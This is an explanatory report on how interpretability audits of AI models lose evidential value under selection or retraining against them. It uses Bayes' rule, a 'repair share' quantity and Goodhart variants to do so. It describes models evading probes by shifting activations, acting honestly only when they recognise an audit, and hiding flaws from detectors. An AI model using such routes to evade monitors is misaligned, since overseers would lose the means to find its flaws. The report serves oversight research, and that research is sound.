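# Which interpretability audit signals keep their value when models are selected or retrained against them

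## What an audit signal is and how selection weakens it

An interpretability audit examines a neural network's internal computations for signs of a flaw that its visible behaviour may not show, such as a disposition to deceive its users. Developers ordinarily test an AI model by giving it inputs and grading its outputs, but a model that behaves well on a finite set of tests may still behave badly elsewhere. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Companies have therefore begun to examine models' internals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried out several interpretability tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the tests run before release,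 includes analyses of the model's internals in its discussion of how reliable the assessment is.

When an audit finds a warning sign, the developer will usually change the training, train again and repeat the audit until the sign is gone, then release the model. The sign may disappear because the flaw is gone, or because the new model has the same flaw in a form that the tool doesn't detect. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise for it, is a general reason to worry about the second possibility.

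An audit signal is an interpretability tool's output about a model's internals, used to judge whether the model has a given flaw. A clean result is one that shows no sign of the flaw. Selection pressure is any process that favours models with clean results.

### Four kinds of signal

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a vector *h* of *d* numbers, called its activations, and *d* runs to several thousand in models of ordinary size. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these vectors form a running total. Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector after layer ℓ is

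$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where *h*₀ encodes the token itself, the attention outputs Attn carry information from one token position to another, and the MLP outputs transform the information at a single position. Since every component adds to the same total, an auditor can ask what the total contains at some point, and also which components put it there.

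A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. The auditor collects examples with known labels, records the activations, and fits a weight vector *w* and an offset *b* so that the score

$$z(h) = w^\top h + b$$

comes out positive on examples that have the property and negative on the others. The researchers behind *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), for instance, fitted harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign responses. A probe outputs one number per token, which the auditor can average or compare with a threshold to reach a verdict on the whole response. The same researchers also fitted groups of 16 probes at one layer and flagged a token if any of the 16 scores was positive. A clean result is a score on the harmless side of the threshold for every response in the test set. The auditor has to name the flaw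 beforehand and to possess examples of it, and what the probe picks up is a correlation. As Barez and colleagues caution, a probe can read a property from activations without showing that the property plays any part in what the model does.

**Sparse features** need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions,

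$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

with nearly all the strengths α zero for any given token. Each direction φ is a sparse feature. Somebody, or another model, then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and gives it a name. The dictionary holds thousands of features, and in large models researchers have recovered millions, so the output is a very long list of numbers per token with only a few of them different from zero. The result is clean if none of the features that the auditor associates with the flaw becomes active on the test inputs. That reassures only as far as the dictionary is good: it may lack a feature for the flaw altogether, and Barez and colleagues cite several findings that many extracted features may have no causal role or may be artefacts of the method.

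A **circuit explanation** describes which components compute a given behaviour and how they connect. It is a graph whose nodes are attention heads, MLP layers or sparse features, and whose edges represent the flow of information between them. The tool commonly assigns a strength to each edge, so the number of values depends on how finely the auditor draws the graph. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a whole dataset of queries, while others trace how the model arrived at its answer to one query. In a clean result, the path to the answer runs through considerations that should be there, such as the relevant facts, and none that shouldn't, such as a representation of whether anybody is watching. Most current methods explain the choice of a single token, which makes them harder to apply to a flaw like deception that unfolds over many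 tokens. The graph may also cover only part of the computation.

A **full mechanistic account** would close that gap. It consists of a description of everything in the computation that matters to the output, which could be about as large as the computation itself, and a single number that bounds what the description leaves out. A clean result would mean that the description contains no mechanism for the flaw and that the remainder is too small to hide one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar standard for understanding a network, which is that one can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Researchers have come closest to a full account in toy cases. For example, they found that one small transformer does modular addition using a Fourier transform,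 a strategy they understood only in retrospect. Nobody has such an account for large models, and Barez and colleagues list incompleteness first among the limits of mechanistic analysis.

How many numbers an audit signal contains affects how much a model has to change to look clean. A single linear probe puts one condition on a vector of several thousand entries, so a model can satisfy it by shifting its activations along one direction and leaving everything orthogonal to it unchanged. A long list of features or a graph imposes more conditions if the auditor checks them all. But auditors often reduce a rich output to a short list of suspicious items, and then the model only has to look clean on those items.

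### Forms of selection pressure

Developers can use any of these signals in several ways, which differ in how much information about the tool ends up in the model's weights.

The mildest form of selection is choosing among finished models. A developer trains several models, audits each, and keeps one that passes. The audit results don't affect training, so they can only narrow the set of candidates. Picking one model out of eight applies at most three bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of possible models.

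Retraining until clean is a stronger form of selection, because the developer changes the training in response to what the audit found. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on how to align early human-level systems, describes this process. When an audit shows a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary, makes a change, trains again, and repeats this until the model appears well aligned. According to the essay, every round applies "a bit of selection pressure" against the audits, so a model that passes only after many rounds may have passed because the process selected for evasion. The essay says that a handful of rounds could lead to failure if the developer has only two or three kinds of audit and some bad luck, but that with a full set of excellent audits, a developer could plausibly go through thousands of rounds without much damage.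 It also says that numerical estimates are shaky because they depend on how likely one thought misalignment was in the first place.

How much a round of auditing and retraining weakens the signal also depends on how the developer chooses what to change. If the audit leads the developer to a batch of badly labelled training data and they remove it, the change addresses the cause, and the next clean result is probably accurate. If the developer tries ten training settings more or less blindly and keeps whichever passes, the change has been selected only for passing the audit. Both cases count as one round or a few, and they look alike from outside.

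A developer can also use the signal as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model produces many outputs, a scoring rule gives each a number, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scoring rule can include a probe, so that a response loses points whenever the probe fires while the model is writing it. The audit then runs many thousands of times in a single training run, and no person reviews the scores before they change the weights. The algorithm receives only the score, with no information about which change in the activations would have improved it, so it has to find better-scoring behaviour by trial and error. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* lists earlier attempts to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and hallucination this way. In a related method, the probe's output determines which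 of two responses the model is trained to prefer.

Passing gradients through the tool removes the need for trial. A gradient is the list of derivatives that shows, for every weight, which small change would lower the training loss, and if the audit tool is itself a differentiable function, the developer can include it in the loss and compute derivatives straight through it. In the experiments with harmfulness and dishonesty probes, the penalty that one probe put on one token was

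$$\max(z(h)+1,\;0),$$

and the researchers added these penalties up over all the probes and averaged the sums over the tokens of the response. The resulting loss is zero once every probe scores every token at −1 or below. For a linear probe the derivative of the score with respect to the activations is simply *w*, the probe's own weight vector, so each training step carries an exact description of what the probe responds to. Nothing in the formula mentions harmful behaviour. When the researchers kept the probes fixed throughout training, the loss duly went to zero while the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1; when they refitted the probes after every update, harmfulness did fall.

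This order of strength holds for equal amounts of use. A thousand rounds of retraining could well put more pressure on a signal than a brief gradient run with a small weight on the probe term. There is also some direct evidence that the form of pressure matters as well as the amount. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), Wehner and Fritz trained models of about a billion parameters with a toxicity probe. They concluded that the training method determines whether the probe remains usable, and that preference training is more promising than a gradient penalty. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also treats iterating against a detector and training against it as separate steps, with training going further, and predicts that both will be more useful the more robust the detector is.

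### What a clean result is worth

The evidential value of a clean result is how far it should lower the probability that the model is flawed. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Write π for the share of models that are flawed before any audit, *s* for the audit's sensitivity (the share of flawed models that it flags) and *f* for the share of sound models that it flags by mistake. Then

$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

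In an invented example, 10% of models are flawed, and the audit flags 90% of the flawed models and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed, and 10 of those pass. Of the 900 sound models, 855 pass. So 10 of the 865 models that pass are flawed, which means a single clean audit lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 10% to about 1.2%.

The answer depends heavily on *s*, which developers seldom know for the flaws that worry them most. The post *Calibrating alignment evals* notes that a 97% pass rate on a test with 60% sensitivity is very different from the same pass rate on a test with 99% sensitivity. With 60% sensitivity in the example above, the audit would miss 40 flawed models instead of 10, and 4.5% of the models judged clean would be flawed.

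The figure of 1.2% still holds if the developer discards flagged models and draws new ones until one passes. The post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes this argument with more pessimistic numbers. In its example, only 10% of models are aligned, 90% of aligned models pass the test, and 90% of misaligned ones fail. If the developer discards failures until one model passes, Bayes' rule gives a 50% chance that it is aligned. Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty to the training loss for failing the test, and for any misaligned model that fails, there is an equally misaligned model with slightly different weights that passes. Then the chance is probably still 10%. The post presents this second answer as an intuition about how training would go, without a theorem to support it.

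Even in the favourable case, the calculation assumes the 10% base rate is known. Someone who has discarded nine models in a row should suspect that the training method produces flawed models more often than they had supposed, and the tenth model, which passed, came from the same method. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the earlier post, makes this point and calls independent trials a very unrealistic assumption. Repeating the same audit on the models that passed doesn't help much, since the flawed models among them are the ones it misses.

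### Repair share

Now let the developer keep the flagged models and retrain each of them until it is clean. In the example the audit flags 135 of the 1,000 models, 90 flawed and 45 sound. All 1,000 end up clean, and the result of the final audit no longer separates one from another. How many are still flawed depends on a quantity that the audit does not report: the repair share, which is the fraction of flagged and retrained flawed models that retraining truly repaired, as opposed to making the flaw undetectable. With repair share *r*, the flawed share of all models becomes

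$$\pi(1-s\,r) = 0.10 - 0.09\,r.$$

| Repair share | Flawed, among all 1,000 models | Flawed, among the 135 retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 2.8% | 13.3% |
| 0.2 | 8.2% | 53.3% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 66.7% |

When the repair share is 0, the flawed share returns to its initial 10%, and a clean result gives no information about whether a model is flawed. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real audit. They assume that retraining never harms a sound model and that every model can eventually be made to pass. The first assumption is the more optimistic one. If retraining introduced an undetected flaw into one in ten of the 45 sound models that the audit flagged by mistake, each figure in the middle column would rise by 0.45 percentage points.

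The right-hand column covers the models that a developer has had to fix. A model that failed once and then passed is more likely to be flawed than a model nobody has audited, unless the repair share is above 0.85. A clean result therefore means much less without the audit history, and a developer who reports the final audit but not the failed ones has left out the more informative part. The repair share would have to reach about 0.98 for retraining to match the 1.2% that comes from discarding flagged models. Developers will retrain anyway, since a large training run costs far too much to discard lightly, but a pass after retraining is weaker evidence that the model is sound.

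The two posts disagree about whether the repair share, *r*, is close to 0 or close to 1, though neither uses the term. A penalty that only moves misaligned models into the passing region has a repair share of zero. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that training on a signal changes both its power to discriminate and the base rate of flawed models, and that a developer can benefit overall if the base rate improves by more than the signal's power to discriminate deteriorates. According to the post, this is most likely when the pressure comes early, before a model's values have settled and before it can fake the test. Such a benefit is possible, and the formula shows what it would require. Once every model passes, the signal can no longer discriminate between them, so any improvement that remains has to come from repairs.

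Repair share is more practical than the final probability for comparing kinds of signal, because it doesn't depend on π, the base rate of serious flaws, about which people disagree by orders of magnitude. The product *s r* is the proportion of flaws that the whole procedure removes, whatever the base rate. A signal that catches more flawed models before any pressure can still remove fewer flaws under pressure. For example, a signal that catches 99% of flawed models but has a repair share of 0.5 removes about half of the flaws, while one that catches only 60% and has a repair share of 0.9 removes 54%. A probe might do well when developers merely retrain in response to it and badly when gradients pass through it, so a repair share is meaningful only for a stated form and amount of pressure. Comparisons of probes, sparse features, circuit explanations and full mechanistic accounts have to specify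 both.

Measuring *r* requires a way to check whether the flaw remains without relying on the signal under test. This is fairly easy for toxic or harmful text because a judge can read the outputs, which is largely why experimenters started there. Wehner and Fritz call toxicity a conservative testbed for the same reason, and expect training on probes to show larger advantages for flaws such as deception, where checking the outputs fails. For those flaws, *r* is also hardest to measure.

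## Four ways a clean reading can part from a safe model

The repair share depends on why a signal stops tracking a flaw under pressure. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In the paper's set-up, a regulator wants a high value of a goal *G* but can observe only a metric *M*, so it permits only states of the world in which *M* reaches a threshold.

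For an audit, the states are the models a developer might end up with, *G* is how safe a model is, and *M* is the audit's reading, where higher means cleaner. A high *M* may not imply a high *G* because the metric is noisy (regressional), because the relationship no longer holds outside the range where it was observed (extremal), because somebody has changed *M* without changing *G* (causal), or because an agent with other goals has interfered (adversarial). These problems often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant write about metrics in general, so the audit cases below were constructed for this report.

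### Regressional

In the simplest case, *M* equals *G* plus independent noise. A model with an unusually clean reading is probably safer than average, but noise probably also made its reading cleaner. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, since any inexact metric will diverge from the goal among the highest readings.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect for normally distributed variables:

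$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\mathbb{E}[G]+(m-\mathbb{E}[M])\,\frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G)+\text{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

Suppose that safety and the reading have a correlation of 0.7 across the models that a training process could produce. Safety then accounts for 0.7² = 0.49 of the variance in the reading, and noise accounts for slightly more. If we rescale safety and the reading to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a model's expected safety is 0.7 times its reading. The highest of 100 readings is about 2.5 on average, so a developer who picks the model with that reading gets an expected safety of about 1.8, compared with 2.5 if they could pick by safety itself. A developer who takes the reading at face value therefore overestimates the model's safety by about 0.75 standard deviations on average. They have still done far better than by choosing at random, and the chosen model has only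 about a 1 in 100 chance of being less safe than average.

In this model, expected safety keeps rising with the reading, though more slowly, so more selection never hurts. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of their environment, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to correct for, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount the reading. An auditor can apply that discount only if they know the correlation between the reading and safety, which is hard to estimate for a flaw with few confirmed examples.

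Suppose a developer fine-tunes a small model 100 times with different random seeds and keeps the version with the cleanest average probe score on 200 test prompts. Part of that version's lead over the others comes from which prompts happened to be in the test set, and part from accidents in the examples used to fit the probe. Testing on new prompts will correct the first error but not the second, because the probe is still the same.

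An auditor using sparse features can average several indicators. If four features each have a correlation of 0.7 with safety and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.89, and the highest-scoring of 100 models has an expected safety of 2.2, compared with 1.8 for a single feature. But the features usually come from one dictionary, and one person or model may have named them all. If all four share half of their error variance, the expected safety is 1.95, and adding more such features can't raise it above about 2.03.

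### Extremal

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves the system outside the range in which people observed the relationship between metric and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The metric may rest on a simplified relationship that was accurate enough in the original range, such as a straight line fitted to a slight curve. Or the relationship itself may differ outside that range, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design tolerance. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

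A probe is fitted to separate harmful from harmless responses using one model's activations, and retraining changes those activations. If the retrained model scores further on the harmless side than any harmless example used to fit the probe, the auditor has no data in that range, so an extremely clean reading deserves more suspicion than a moderately clean one.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the earlier model has a similar problem. After retraining, whatever represents the flaw may fall into the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so that none of the suspicious features activate. The auditor can at least measure the unreconstructed part and see that it has grown, a warning that a probe score alone doesn't provide.

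Whether strong selection merely becomes inefficient or stops working altogether depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* the error, and ask what happens to *V* as one insists on ever higher *U*. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. If *X* and *V* are independent, *X* is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and the tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter, then

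$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V].$$

With the strictest selection, the expected true value is therefore no better than that of a random draw. If the tail of *X* is lighter than any exponential and *V* has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit as selection tightens.

This is because the tails of the distributions determine whether a total of 4 is more likely to come from two deviations of 2 or from a single deviation of 4. For a normal variable, the negative logarithm of the probability density grows as *x*²/2, and larger values mean lower probability. Two deviations of 2 give a sum of 4, while a single deviation of 4 gives 8. A high total therefore most likely combines moderately high true value with moderately high error, so selecting on the total brings in both. For a heavy-tailed variable, the negative logarithm might grow as √*x*,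 which gives 2.8 for two deviations of 2 and only 2 for a single deviation of 4. A high total then most likely consists of one extreme part and one ordinary part, and if only the error has heavy tails, the extreme part is almost always the error.

To see the effect on an audit, suppose that in the earlier example one model in 1,000 has a reading above every ordinary one, for reasons unrelated to its safety.

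| Candidates | Highest ordinary reading | Expected safety, normal error only | Expected safety, with one freak reading in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 0.00 |

Freak readings make almost no difference with 10 candidates, but with 10,000 the top reading is nearly always one of them, and the developer would do about as well by picking a model at random. The return to the average also explains why *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that metric and goal are negatively correlated among the top readings when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Few developers will ever choose among 10,000 finished models, but training on a signal can search much more widely than that.

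The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which sets out the same mathematics informally, classes heavy-tailed error as regressional because the error is still independent noise. But heavy-tailed error belongs with the extremal cases in its consequences, because what an auditor learns from ordinary readings doesn't carry over to the highest ones. A commenter on the post objects to the assumption of independence, arguing that people worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works in familiar circumstances can become unrelated or even opposed to the goal in others, and that independent noise doesn't describe this.

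Kwa and colleagues accept that independence probably fails in practice, and they show why this matters with an example. The true value, *V*, is standard normal, and the error has mean zero at every *V* but is nonzero only when *V* is between −1 and 1. The proxy is unbiased and no error has heavy tails, yet very high readings come only from candidates in that middle range, and the expected true value returns to zero. An audit that was erratic on moderately safe models and exact on all others would fail in the same way.

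Kwa and colleagues also studied errors in real reward models, which are networks trained to predict which responses people prefer. They sampled 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and searched automatically for high-scoring inputs. The scores from the two reward models looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case on random text. In an earlier study, Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's score as the true score and optimised against smaller models that imitated it. The true score first rose and then fell. Light-tailed error that is independent of the true score can't produce that fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in reward models depend on the true score.

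Work since then has mostly examined this dependence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, selection on *M* keeps raising the goal, whatever their correlation. The expected goal at a high threshold *m* is approximately

$$\frac{\text{Var}(G)+\text{Cov}(G,\xi)}{\text{Var}(G)+\text{Var}(\xi)+2\,\text{Cov}(G,\xi)}\;m,$$

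where ξ is the error. The condition on the variances matters, because the numerator can turn negative when the error varies more than the goal and is strongly opposed to it. An audit that gave its most flattering errors to the most flawed models could then select for flaws even with perfectly normal errors. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to go with low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to its minimum, which is worse than the return to the average that Kwa and colleagues found.

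Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied best-of-*N* selection, in which a system generates *N* responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If *Q*(*u*) is the average true quality of responses at quantile *u* of the score, the expected quality of the winner is

$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The weight *Nu*^(*N*−1) concentrates near *u* = 1. At *N* = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. A defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores is therefore practically invisible until *N* reaches about 1/δ, as with the freak readings in the table. When true values are bounded and errors are independent, quality approaches its maximum as *N* grows if the errors are normal, levels off if they are Laplace (with exponential tails), and returns to the average if their tails are heavier. When errors were largest on bad responses, even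 normal noise made the selected response worse than a random pick. In one simulation that failed this way, the score still ranked responses with an accuracy of 0.828, so good ranking accuracy offers little protection against this failure.

Gui and colleagues tested real pools of 32 responses per prompt across 65 combinations of task and reward model. They found few such failures, all in code generation, which is fairly reassuring for modest amounts of selection. But they also prove that no finite pool can show what would happen beyond its own size. This seriously limits audits, because a developer who has trained eight models has only eight readings and can learn almost nothing from them about the tail.

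Developers commonly try to keep the trained model close to its starting point, but this doesn't solve the problem. They usually penalise the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities have changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence, because they only need to produce a few extreme outputs slightly more often. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises such rare but large changes more heavily, and shows that this limits reward growth for one broad family of heavy-tailed distributions. Its best-of-*n* bound lets the reward grow only as a power of log *n*. Such bounds are useful for limiting how far a reading can inflate, but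 they don't make the inflated part informative about safety.

### Causal

Choosing among finished models doesn't change them, so a signal that merely correlates with the flaw is good enough for that purpose. It may not be enough when the developer changes a model in order to change its reading. Manheim and Garrabrant describe several versions of this problem. In the simplest, metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric directly, like a teacher who raises a pupil's marks without teaching anything.

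With a probe, the manipulation takes one line of algebra. Let *ŵ* be the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and remove that direction from every activation vector:

$$h' = h-(\hat w^\top h)\,\hat w.$$

Removing a probe's direction from the activations makes its score equal to its offset *b* on every input, whatever the model is doing. Whether this also removes the flaw depends on whether later layers used that direction. Suppose a model misleads users when it computes that they can't check its answer, and the same computation also leaves a trace of hesitant phrasing in the activations. A probe trained on deceptive and honest responses may learn that trace. Removing it would make the model sound less hesitant without stopping the deception, and a training penalty on the probe's score could have the same result.

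Before retraining the flawed model, an auditor can test this by running it on inputs where it shows the flaw, deleting the direction at the relevant layer, and checking whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the model deceives in 60 of 100 scenarios. If it still deceives in 58 of them with the direction deleted, the direction probably only accompanies the flaw. If the count drops to 5, while deleting a random direction of similar strength leaves it at 59, the direction helps produce the deception. The auditor can also add a multiple of *ŵ* to the activations in scenarios where the model is honest and check whether it begins to deceive.

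Neither test is conclusive. The model may hold the same information in several directions, so deleting one that it uses may have little effect. Adding a large vector may disrupt the model in ways that only resemble the flaw. The auditor also needs scenarios in which the flaw is visible. A direction that passes both tests was a cause of the behaviour in the model tested, but retraining may give the model another way to produce it.

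Suppose an auditor finds a sparse feature that is active on passages about lying and labels it "deception". Training the model to keep this feature inactive may leave it unable to discuss lying, even though it still lies. The auditor can catch the mistake by testing the edges of a circuit explanation with interventions, which would show that the feature has no path to the false answer. But if the circuit does show the true path and the developer penalises it, the model may learn to produce the same answer through components that the graph leaves out, and the new graph will look clean because it is incomplete.

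### Adversarial

In the cases so far, nobody was trying to defeat the audit. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goals that takes the regulator's metric into account. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent only has to make the metric's errors coincide with what it wants, and the regulator then brings about that outcome by selecting on the metric. Gao and colleagues define the adversarial case as a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. They left it out of their experiments because their models, which had at most a few billion parameters, weren't capable enough to do this, and they warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could.

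Ordinary training can produce a similar result without any such agent. If exploiting a gap in the probe is the shortest way to a lower loss, gradient descent will find it. The resulting model need not represent the audit or prefer a particular outcome. This is extremal or causal Goodhart, even when people describe the model as having "learned to fool the probe". A model works against the audit only if it has information about the audit and a goal that a clean result serves, and acts on both.

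The two cases call for different precautions. If training exploited a gap in one signal, that gap is specific to the signal, so a second signal that the developer kept out of training may still detect the flaw. A model that works against audits in general may also look clean on the second signal, even without training against it. An accidental gap can occur in a mildly flawed model as easily as in a dangerous one, but a model with more to hide has more reason to hide it, so the worst models would be overrated the most. Gui and colleagues' results and Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula both suggest that selecting models on such a signal can be worse than choosing at random.

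A model may recognise the test prompts as an audit and answer them honestly for that reason. A deception probe then gives a clean result, which is correct for those prompts because the model isn't deceiving anybody when it answers them. A circuit explanation of the same answers might include a path from a representation of being tested to the honest reply, which would be a warning sign. This richer signal helps only if its graph covers that path and the auditor looks for it.

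Training on a signal could also turn an accidental gap into an adversarial problem. Manheim and Garrabrant model what they call the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones. An incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's own goal, and the agent then looks for the easiest way to raise the metric. The theory doesn't determine whether a model rewarded for clean results will likewise come to pursue them for their own sake or will learn only the behaviour the reward was meant to encourage.

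### What a richer signal changes

A richer signal helps most with regressional error, as long as its parts aren't all wrong in the same cases. It also helps with causal error if the auditor has tested the parts by intervention, because the auditor can then remove those that merely correlate with what the audit is meant to detect before anyone trains on them. Without that testing, a list of a thousand features may contain more of these correlates than a single probe does.

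Extremal error shrinks only in part. The closest evidence is an analogy from Gao and colleagues, who varied the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Under best-of-*n* selection the true score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, and β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, so optimisation could go further before the true score turned down. But larger reward models were still proxies of the same kind, a single number learned from examples, and the turn came later without disappearing. Sparse features and circuits might postpone it in a similar way, and a reconstruction error gives the auditor some chance of noticing that it has come.

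More detail affects adversarial error the least. It gives the auditor more places to look, but the model under audit produces all of that detail. To rule out adversarial error, an auditor would need a sound check, one that passes only if the stated property holds, and adding features or edges doesn't turn an audit signal into a sound check.

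## The view that any signal trained against is lost

Many people who work on AI safety believe that developers should never train a model on the output of their interpretability tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the reason in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that someone who optimises against a detector of unaligned thoughts is partly optimising for more aligned thoughts, but also "partially optimizing for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". More generally, he wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

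Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned this view into a prohibition in a 2025 post called "The Most Forbidden Technique". Steven Byrnes quotes its central passage in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Mowshowitz distinguishes a model's final output, the method by which the model arrived at it, and the technique people use to analyse that method. He says developers may train only on the output, because they need the technique to find out whether a model is misbehaving. If they train on the technique, the model learns to obscure its thinking, and "You will rapidly lose your ability to know what is going on". He expects developers to lose that ability where they most need it. But he calls the optimisation pressure the technique supplies precious, and advises developers to use it wisely rather than ignore what they learn from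 it.

Byrnes calls this argument "100% right" for large language models trained in the straightforward way. Training on a penalty computed from a model's activations changes the weights that produce them, so it can lower the penalty by changing the activations the tool reads. He allows an exception for tools refined enough that no problematic thought could escape detection, which he considers unlikely, and he defends a different arrangement modelled on the human brain.

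*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* puts the argument in terms of natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviours that interpretability tools catch, and further training for capability creates new ones. As this cycle repeats, the bad behaviours that survive are increasingly ones the tools miss. This requires only some variation in how detectable the behaviours are, and many repetitions.

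### The test-set argument

Researchers who train a classifier keep some labelled examples out of training as a test set. A good score on the test set is evidence that the classifier will work on new examples, whereas a good score on the training examples may only reflect memorisation. For the same reason, a language model's good behaviour in situations that resemble training is weak evidence about the model, since training rewarded that behaviour. Yudkowsky adds that a strategically aware system can choose its outputs to deceive, so inspecting its behaviour can't settle questions about what it is concealing. The remaining option is to audit the model's internals, which is informative because nobody has trained the model to pass that audit.

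Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, objected to this argument in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argued that all training puts pressure on some proxy for what developers want, and he saw no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. A commenter replied that the important thing is to keep some detector out of training. Developers who train on behaviour can still examine its earlier causes, first the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while it reasons towards an answer, and then the internals. But if developers train on the internals and the bad behaviour stops, the commenter wrote, "the obvious possibility is that now you've just got obfuscated internals", and there is no earlier cause left to examine.

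The test-set argument is a good reason to hold some signal out of training, but it doesn't determine which one. A developer could train on a probe and keep circuit explanations for the audit, or train on a probe for one concept and audit with probes for others. Nanda replied similarly that interpretability includes several techniques, some of which might survive when others break, and that nonlinear probes might still work where linear ones had failed. He also granted that all of them might turn out to be fragile. The argument therefore rules out all training on internal signals only if training on one signal also damages the others.

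The same commenter also argued that, in practice, AI companies assume that a training method doesn't cause obfuscation until somebody shows that it does. A company that finds a detector useful for suppressing unwanted behavior, such as cheating on tasks, will train on it even if nobody has a second detector to check the result. Nanda thought that outside researchers could easily demonstrate obfuscation where it occurs, but he expected it to be harder to persuade companies that the damaged tool had been worth keeping, because interpretability has so far proved useful for little except probes that detect misuse.

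The commenter's worry is the more serious one for audits. When a company makes a performance benchmark unreliable by training on it, users eventually notice that the product is worse than its scores suggest. A detector of hidden flaws that becomes unreliable in the same way finds fewer flaws, just as it would if the flaws had been removed. Because this error is hard to notice, it justifies some caution even when nobody knows how likely it is.

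### Starting again instead of training on the audit

An earlier, milder position treats a failed audit as a reason to start again. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). The post is based on long exchanges with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, but Hubinger warned that it gives his own interpretation. In this account, interpretability gives developers a "mulligan", a free second shot in golf. Before deployment, they examine what the model has learned, and if they find a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, they discard the model and try again.

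Olah's team was trying to make such audits catch flaws reliably instead of by luck. It measured progress with an "auditing game", in which one researcher alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the cases the network gets wrong.

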